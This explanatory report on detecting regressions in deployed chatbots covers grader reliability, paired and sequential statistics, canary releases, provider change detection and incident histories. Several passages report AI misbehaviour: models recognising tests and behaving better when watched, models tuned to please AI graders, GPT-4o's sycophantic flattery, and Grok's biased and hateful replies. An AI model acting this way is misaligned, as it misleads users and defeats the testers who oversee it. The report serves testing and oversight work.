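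Other studies found rates from almost zero to about 14%, though each measured something slightly different. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four graders judge the same answers ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some flips may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

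Average scores are much steadier than single verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, rerunning the main grader never changed which models were in the top group. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in conversations that include images, found that average scores varied little when a grader scored the same replies three times. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, found that the uncertainty from repeated grading was small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. Successive versions of a chatbot may score that close together.

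### Consistent graders can still be wrong

The grader's instructions affect both its verdicts and how repeatable they are. When Yorke asked for only a verdict and dropped several other instructions, just 5.6% of the outcomes changed on a rerun. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about four points. The experiment had almost no independently checked answers, so it can't show which set of verdicts was more accurate.

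*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured how accurately models grade with different prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra was 99.6% accurate with the basic prompt and 83.5% accurate with a long one, while GPT-5.5 was 100% and 98% accurate. A developer therefore cannot assume that a prompt that works with one grader will work with another.

A grader can be consistent and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders, including several models from early 2026, in *Reliability without Validity*. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with itself, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it chose the answer in one position 62.5% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position preference. If a regression test always put the new version's reply second, a grader with Gemini's bias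 would favour the same version on every run.

The graders also differed in accuracy. On 350 pairs where one answer was objectively better, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label 95.6% of the time, GPT-5.4 81.2% and GPT-5.4 mini 69.6%. GPT-5.4 mini's score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Grading errors make a real decline harder to detect. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of good replies and accepts 30% of bad ones. If the chatbot's true rate of right answers falls from 90% to 87%, the measured rate falls from 88.5% to about 86.6%. The measured fall is about two points instead of three, so detecting it takes about 4,500 trials per version instead of about 1,770.

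Repeating the grading does not correct such errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with a maximum score of 1,000. Most models needed only one or two readings per essay to give a stable score, but the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Averaging more readings from one of them would make its score more precise without removing its bias.

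Models used as graders also change between versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points. If a school had switched graders between two years, its pupils could have appeared to get much worse when only the marking had changed. The provider withdrew one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, from general access during the study, so it never marked the English essays.

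This breaks the assumption that a tester controls everything except the thing under test. If the shoe shop updates its chatbot and its grader in the same week, either change could cause a lower score. The shop can separate the two effects by having the new grader mark the old chatbot's replies, if it kept them.

Chatbots and the models that grade them may also come to share blind spots. Developers often train models on scores from other models, which can reinforce the grader's preferences. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which might not match what the user wants. This is an impression from use and user feedback, not a measurement, but a model grader would be poorly placed to catch this kind of failure.

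### Cases the tests leave out

In ordinary software, testers can measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. The shop's returns function has one branch for December purchases and another for the rest of the year, so one date in December and one in another month can test both. Coverage isn't a useful measure for a language model, because almost any prompt, even "Hello", runs nearly all of the code that computes the reply.

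Huo and colleagues write that no replacement is widely accepted for testing AI agents, which use a model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. Developers choose test cases by judgment, for example by looking for unusual inputs or grouping similar queries. In the open-source agent projects the paper cites, only 7% to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, speed, and recovery from errors.

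Real messages can differ from test prompts in ways that matter, as OpenAI's simulation study and Laban and colleagues' experiments with piecemeal conversations showed. Conversations also multiply the number of cases. If customers make 50 kinds of request, there are 50 cases for a single message but more than 312 million possible sequences of five. If the chatbot also uses three tools, and each can succeed, fail or time out, each sequence has 27 versions, which makes more than eight billion in total. Memory adds more cases, since the same conversation can go differently depending on what the system stored from an earlier visit. The chatbot will handle many of these cases alike, but testers can't tell which ones by reading the code.

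Tools also create failures that don't appear in the final reply. The shoe shop's chatbot might tell a customer "Your refund is on its way" after refunding someone else's order. A test would miss this mistake unless it checked which order number the chatbot sent to the payment system. Huo and colleagues note that developers can often inspect these intermediate steps but rarely write automatic tests for them. Agents often take more than 40 steps to fix a software problem. If each step had an independent 99% chance of going right, only 67% of 40-step tasks would finish without an error.

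One working safeguard can also hide a failure in another. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants with requests for help in evading screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the external biological filters switched off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. Every variant with full production safeguards refused, so a test of the complete product would have found no regression, even though the early variant would have offered little protection if the filters had failed. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

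### Tests that a model may recognise

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Test prompts often have recognisable features, such as a standard layout, invented company names or an unusually tidy problem, and these can affect the reply like any other text in the context. If the model learned in training that replies to such prompts are usually checked closely, it may follow rules more carefully in tests than in ordinary use.

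OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. It does not consider this harmful in itself, but says a model would need it to get around monitoring or safeguards built in through training. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report published in September 2026, OpenAI says readers should interpret good test results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

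Researchers usually check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay readable as training continues, so a lack of visible signs is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. Even if it has, it might have behaved the same way without recognising it. To find out, a tester has to compare how the model behaves on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use.

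This problem is most serious for tests of deception or dangerous behaviour, where a model might have learned to behave well only when it is being observed. It matters less for the shoe shop's questions about returns, but even there an operator should be wary of a test suite in which every message is polite, complete and correctly spelled.

### What a passed suite establishes

Suppose the shoe shop draws 1,000 messages at random from its real traffic, and the new version answers all of them correctly. If the grading is reliable, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such messages is below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. This rules out a return to the chatbot that opened a quarter of its replies with "No", but the new version could still fail on nearly 3,000 messages in a million.

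The same result from 1,000 messages the developers wrote would justify less confidence, because nobody knows how well the messages represent what customers ask. It would justify even less if the team had kept adjusting the system prompt until those messages passed. In either case, the result applies to the model, instructions, tools and servers the shop tested, and to the qualities its grader checked.

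A test suite built from past failures can show that a known fault has returned, but it can't estimate how often the chatbot will fail in new ways. OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publication, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

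## Which testing and release methods work better, and what do they cost?

A team that tests the old and new versions of a chatbot on the same cases can detect a small decline with about a third as many cases as it would need if it tested each version on a separate sample. The team must still be able to run the old version and must know exactly how the new one differs.

### Pinning what the team controls

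Pinning a model means calling a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. The same practice applies to the system prompt, tool definitions, settings and the documents the chatbot searches. If the shoe shop stores a numbered copy of each, it can rebuild last month's chatbot and change one part at a time.

Pinning has little downside until the provider retires the snapshot. Nobody can run new cases on the old version after that, so the team has to finish its comparison before the retirement date. Stored replies are only a partial substitute because they cover only the questions already asked.

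### Comparing pairs

Suppose the shop has 1,000 test cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 870. If the shop treats these results as two separate samples, the difference between 90% and 87% has a p-value of about 0.035. That is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. But both versions answered the same questions, so the shop can also see which results changed:

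| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 80 |

McNemar's test uses only the 70 cases whose result changed. If the versions were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ new failures and $c$ new passes, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-20)^2}{70} \approx 12.9$$

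which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. A more cautious version, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, subtracts one from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it. It gives about 0.0005.

The evidence is stronger because a comparison of separate samples has to allow for one version happening to get harder questions. Pairing removes that possibility, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, points out. The approximate number of cases needed for 80% power is

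$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of cases whose result changes and $\delta$ is the net loss. With $d$ at 7% and $\delta$ at 3%, as in the shop's example, $n$ is about 610, compared with about 1,770 per version for separate samples. At one minute per reply, a person could judge both sets of replies in about 20 hours instead of 59. The saving disappears if the two versions fail on unrelated cases. About 20% of results would then change, and the formula again gives nearly 1,800.

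Some test results change between runs of the same model. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a group of 18 flawed problems that Claude Opus 5 was supposed to reject. The model rejected 9 on the first run and 8 on the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11. It rejected four problems only on the first run and three only on the second, so McNemar's test correctly found no evidence of a difference between the runs.

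Such noise still makes a real decline harder to see. If an inconsistent grader added 50 false failures and 50 false passes to the shop's 70 changes, the p-value would rise from 0.0003 to about 0.02. The shop can reduce the noise by running and grading each case several times and comparing the averages.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) states that its data violate this assumption because each task appears in five pairs, so it also reports how many whole tasks gained or lost.

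A small test suite may produce too few changed results to show a statistically significant difference. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 paired scenarios and calculates its sensitivity from the number of results that change. If only five change, the exact p-value is 0.0625 even if all five are new failures, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

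McNemar's test gives every case the same weight. If a new version corrected 60 clumsy replies but began promising refunds to five people who weren't owed them, the test would still show a significant improvement. Someone should therefore read the newly failing replies, whatever the p-value.

### Stopping early

A sequential test can let a team catch a badly broken version without running all 600 cases. The team checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 causes false alarms far more than 5% of the time. A sequential test avoids this because its stopping limits account for the repeated checks.

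*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for this purpose. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its chatbot still passes 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each pass adds $\ln(0.8/0.9)$, or −0.118, and each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or 0.693. The shop accepts the chatbot if the score falls to −2.25 and rejects it if the score rises to 2.89. These limits keep false alarms to about 5% and missed declines to about 10%.

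The sequential test would stop after twenty passes in a row or five failures in a row. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100 runs. Bhardwaj puts the sequential test's average at 52 runs if the chatbot is fine and 34 if it has declined, but the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is still only a little over half of what the fixed-size test needs.

AgentAssay also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", in addition to pass and fail. Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of at least 85%. If the chatbot passes 45 of 50 runs, the verdict is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval extends below 85%. The verdict is still inconclusive at 90 of 100 runs, but it is a pass at 180 of 200.

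For a suite with many scenarios, Bhardwaj uses Holm's correction. With 20 slices, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% instead of 64%, though it makes a decline in any single slice harder to detect.

The savings matter most for agents that use tools over many steps. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The paper's own 7,605 test runs cost only $227 in total. Its sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average instead of 100, which cut the cost of a check from 28.7 cents to 6.4 cents.

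Every run in that comparison passed, though, so 22 is close to the fewest runs the test could have needed. Bhardwaj also summarised each run as a "fingerprint" of features such as the tools used and the structure of the steps. He reports that comparing fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, while comparing pass/fail results detected none. But Bhardwaj had not deliberately introduced any regressions, so nobody can tell how many of the detections were false alarms. He describes experiments with deliberate regressions as still in preparation.

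The paper also claims a 100% saving from analysing records of earlier runs. These records can reveal faults in the version that produced them, but as Bhardwaj acknowledges, a team has to run a new version to find out whether it has regressed.

### Finding the slices that got worse

Slice tests require sorting the cases into groups first, which few operators have done. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates this sorting for an AI agent that fixes software bugs. The program reads logs of the old version's runs and measures, for example, how the agent moved between reading code, editing it and testing it. It then searches for slices of roughly 5 to 19 tasks in which the runs look alike and nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. After a change, the team runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version, and the program ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got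 worse.

The researchers tried this on 500 tasks and four changes, two to the model and two to the prompt. When the agent switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but its failure rate also rose in 7 of the 52 slices. To score the rankings, they measured how quickly someone working down the list would find the slices that got worse. CASPER scored between 0.47 and 0.61, and a random order scored between 0.40 and 0.45.

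These gains are modest, and the way the team measured them favoured CASPER. For each change, the paper reports the best of 12 variants of the method. The researchers also balanced their trials so that half the slices had got worse, compared with 7 of 52 in the Claude upgrade. With one task per slice, CASPER's scores were 8% to 34% better than random. With four, they were 37% to 46% better, but that required running about 200 of the 500 tasks.

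Muse and colleagues count any rise in a slice's failure rate as a regression, so one extra failure in a slice of five tasks is enough. Because the program groups tasks partly by whether the old version solved them, many slices start with no failures and can only get worse. Some of the seven may therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs, which a second run of the old version would help measure. The evidence so far supports using CASPER to decide where to look first, but not to block a release.

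### Checking answers against each other

A team can find some faults without knowing the right answer. Metamorphic testing, as software engineers call it, checks whether two outputs are consistent with each other. If a shopper changes the purchase date from 1 March to 8 March, the return deadline should also move by a week. If the shopper mentions that the shoes are blue, the deadline should stay the same.

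Engineers already use such tests on compilers, databases and search engines. They are harder to apply to chatbots because a chatbot's answers vary. At a temperature of 1, the shop's chatbot would give different opening words to two identical returns questions about 49% of the time, so a test that compared single replies would raise false alarms about that often. The shop should instead ask each phrasing of the question many times and check whether replies to different phrasings disagree more often than replies to the same phrasing.

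A chatbot that wrongly tells every customer they have 60 days to return their shoes will pass all of these checks, because its answers are consistent. AgentAssay includes four families of relations for agents, but the paper offers little evidence of how many faults such checks would catch.

### Replaying a recorded failure

After a serious failure, programmers want a test that will fail if the same fault returns. This is difficult for an agent because the model may choose different words next time, and the customer order it looked up may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, so a developer can later replay some of these steps from the record and run others with new code.

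In one example, an agent was asked to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the trading tool read the figure as a number of shares and sold 1,000, worth about $190,000. The replay reuses the model's recorded instruction but runs the tool again. If the developer has added a limit on trade size, the tool blocks the sale and the test passes. If the replay also reused the tool's recorded result, it would show the bad sale even after the repair.

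Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including an oversized refund and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 affected details such as a status label, but the tools still blocked the dangerous action.

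Recording a step takes about 23 microseconds. Replaying the whole suite takes about 4 milliseconds and calls no model. A recorded customer conversation may contain personal data, so Chronicle removes sensitive values before saving it.

Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the six incidents are short and artificial, and that a simple program stood in for the model in all of them. The method is suited to finding faults in the software around a model, such as a refund tool that doesn't check who owns the order. But if the instructions come from the record, the test can't show whether a new model would give the tool a bad instruction. To find that out, the shop would have to run the new model from the recorded situation many times and count how often it makes the mistake.

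### Releasing to a few users first

Before any customer sees a new version, the shop can run it on copies of live messages, grade its replies, and discard them. This lets the shop compare how the old and new versions answer the same real questions. The test doubles the cost of running the model while it lasts, and the shop has to disconnect the new version's tools so that it doesn't issue duplicate refunds. The test also can't show how customers would respond to the new replies.

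A canary release shows whether a new version performs worse than the old one. The operator gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users, leaves everyone else on the old one, and compares the two groups over the same period. An operator who only compared this week with last week could mistake the effects of a holiday rush for a regression.

If each conversation has an independent probability $p$ of failing, the number needed to see at least one failure with probability $q$ is

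$$n = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, an operator needs about 6,900 conversations for an even chance of seeing it at least once, 30,000 for a 95% chance and 46,000 for a 99% chance. If each user has one conversation, the operator has to expose that many users to the chatbot.

With a 1% canary release, a service with three million conversations a day could test a new version on 30,000 conversations in one day. If the shoe shop has 500 conversations a day and gives the new version to 10% of its customers, it would need 600 days to reach the same number, and even a full release would take 60 days. Canary releases therefore protect the customers of a large provider much better than those of a small business.

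These figures also assume that someone recognises the failure when it happens. If the shop relies on complaints and only one affected customer in 20 complains, it will need about 600,000 conversations for a 95% chance of hearing about the fault. By then, about 60 customers will probably have received the wrong answer, compared with about three if the shop had checked every reply.

Some faults take time to appear, even with many users. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a half-hour trial would have missed it however many people took part. A wrongly promised refund may not be discovered until the customer asks for the money weeks later. An operator may therefore hold the canary at the same size for a set period before expanding it, but this delays the new version's improvements, including any safety fixes, for everyone else.

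Monitoring has to continue after the full release because it can catch failures that the tests before release didn't cover. The shop can grade a random sample of conversations and watch for changes in complaints, refunds and requests for a human. Bhardwaj rightly objects that monitoring finds a regression only after it has reached users, and that teams often choose alarm thresholds by rule of thumb.

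When monitoring finds a problem, the quickest remedy is usually to roll back to the old version, which requires the old prompt, tools and documents as well as the old model. Before the release, nobody has a reason to explain away bad results, so that is a good time to decide what failure rate will trigger a rollback. A rollback can't recover a refund or unsend an email. An operator also can't reverse a change that the provider made, so a business that depends on its chatbot needs a second model it has already tested, or people who can take over.

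### Noticing a change nobody announced

To find out from outside whether a provider has changed a service, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts, such as one from last month and one from today. For each pair of replies, their test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

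where each $\bar{k}$ is the average number of matches between replies from the two sets named. Suppose two old replies match at 30 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new reply match at only 25. Then $D$ is 30 + 30 − 50, or 10. To see whether chance could explain this, the user can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and check how often $D$ comes out as large.

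With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of known alterations, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. In the summer of 2024, the researchers used it to audit 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

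A difference doesn't necessarily mean a service is worse. In Gao and colleagues' tests on programming problems, larger values of $D$ were only moderately associated with larger gaps in accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing the test doesn't prove a service is honest, because the result covers only the prompts the auditor tried. That study applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official model on both maths and science questions.

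A single audit costs less than a dollar, but frequent audits add up. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Some services return the most likely tokens with each reply, along with the logarithm of each token's probability. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this several times. They average each token's log probability, which smooths out small differences caused by rounding, and compare the averages with earlier ones.

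They tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Its score is the chance that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table includes their estimates of what it would cost to check one service every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
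| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Hourly testing means 8,760 tests a year, about 438 of which would be false alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the researchers monitored 189 real services for more than four months, they therefore reported only shifts that were large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

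The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, including a dated snapshot of GPT-4o that they followed from June to December 2025. This is some evidence that pinning works, at least for that provider and period. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a new model from a new server, and a provider could evade it by recognising the test requests.

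A more recent method, B3IT, needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for very short prompts for which a model at temperature zero returns different first tokens on repeated requests. The top two tokens are then almost exactly tied, so a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one every time. They sample five such prompts three times each and compare the results with an earlier record. B3IT scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year.

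In a 23-day trial on 53 services, B3IT detected lasting changes in eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. But the trial left out expensive services, and B3IT works best at temperature zero, a setting that many leading models of late 2026 reject or ignore. For those models, an operator may have to go back to comparing longer samples of text.

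All of these methods detect a difference without showing whether it matters. It makes sense to run a cheap check every hour or day and repeat the full paired comparison when the check detects a change. The shop would need stored, graded replies from before the change, because it can no longer run the old version.

### Matching the method to the failure

A comparison can reveal only the failures that its test cases trigger. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests a separate set of cases for each kind of risk. The shoe shop's cases might include questions with known answers, requests for medical advice about foot pain, attempts to get another customer's address, and messages designed to make the chatbot ignore its instructions. The table shows which method suits each kind of failure.

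| Failure | Most suitable method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small fall in overall quality | Paired comparison on several hundred cases or more | A few serious errors among many small improvements |
| Large fall in quality | Sequential test, often with a few dozen runs | Falls smaller than the one it was set to detect |
| Decline on one kind of request | Slice tests with corrected thresholds | Groups with too few cases |
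| Contradictory answers to related questions | Relation-based test with repeated runs | Answers that are consistently wrong |
| Return of a known fault in a tool | Replay of the recorded incident | New faults, and bad instructions from a new model |
| Rare failure, or one that depends on real users | Canary release, waiting period and monitoring | Failures that nobody reports or that need more traffic |
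| Unannounced change by the provider | Log-probability tracking, B3IT or Model Equality Testing | Whether the change made the answers worse |

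## How did known regressions reach the public?

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both had test suites, human testers and trial releases to small groups of users, but still released changes that made their chatbots worse. Both companies later explained publicly what had happened, as did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after three incidents with its chatbot Grok. Their accounts cover ten changes made between February 2025 and April 2026.

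### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account of how this happened.

The flattery arose from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

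Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and, using invented scores, a frank reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives user feedback 20% of the total weight, the frank reply still scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change of the same size raises that weight to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour it.

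OpenAI's test results before the release mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, which weakens any claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

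OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing the results with those of the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. But the test relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had also trained the model on thumbs-up clicks. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, whatever its other faults, and a larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

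Before each release, experienced staff spend time talking to the model, and some of them warned that this one "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between acting on these concerns and relying on the good metrics. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The company then watched early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. The last users got the old version back about five days after the release began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

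OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates. It hadn't announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

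### Grok's instructions, February to July 2025

Grok replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when a user tags it in a post. In February 2025, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok revealed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had added the instruction thinking it would help. xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

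In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, which said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI took more than a day to explain, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

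Whoever made the May change bypassed xAI's review process, according to IT-Online. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

The problem in February and May was that one person could change the model's instructions, which it roughly followed. A regression test would have helped only if xAI's software had refused to load any prompt that hadn't passed it. A test that staff ran as part of the review wouldn't have stopped the May change, because the review itself failed.

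On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok made antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI published its explanation late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some code that Grok relied on, and the update unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. To find out which ones mattered, engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time and observe the effect. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of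 the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

These lines were dangerous in a public thread. The earlier posts are part of the model's context, so if they are hateful, an instruction to match their tone makes a hateful reply more likely. If someone tags Grok again, that reply may be part of the context too. xAI said the lines had caused Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread and to put engagement ahead of its values.

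The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. in California. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate at once, but Grok went on posting for at least three more hours. This was less than two months after the company had promised round-the-clock monitoring. xAI then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Outsiders doubted parts of this account. Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which suggested that users had manipulated it. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, and Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Obedience to users can't explain those replies, but the three lines might, since they instructed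 Grok to be blunt and engaging regardless of what the user wanted.

xAI added the line about politically incorrect claims shortly before the antisemitic posts began and later removed it, but did not include it among the three lines it blamed. Because this line and the blamed ones were introduced so close together, outsiders can't separate their effects. xAI could have done so by publishing how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. The published prompts didn't settle the matter either, because by xAI's own account the old instructions had entered through other code.

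James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that "Grok was badly tuned". In The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk's rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale*, a reprint from the Financial Times, he suggests that platforms can avoid such errors by running regression tests and simulations and auditing how people use their models. xAI's own ablations support him in the July case. Engineers had to reproduce the behaviour to find the harmful lines, and if they could reproduce it after the release, they could probably have found it before. The tests would have needed to include threads with extremist posts, because ordinary questions might never have triggered the fault.

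An anonymous former xAI employee told the same newspaper that staff were trying to force Grok towards a particular view "without sufficient safety testing". This is only one source, but in its explanation xAI described the experiments after the incident in some detail and mentioned no test that the update had passed beforehand.

The New York Times ran a kind of regression test on Grok from outside xAI, summarised by FlowingData. It asked Grok questions from a survey of political views over time and compared the answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the shifts to the left were presumably unintended. Some of these shifts may be noise, but they also fit Commey's finding that a prompt edit can improve one task and damage another.

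### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's report on its failures in the summer of 2025, traces a month of complaints to three faults in the machinery that runs Claude. The failures involved neither new training nor new instructions. The company runs Claude on three kinds of processor: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

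| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Servers produced stray characters and broken code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Software lost the most likely token | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

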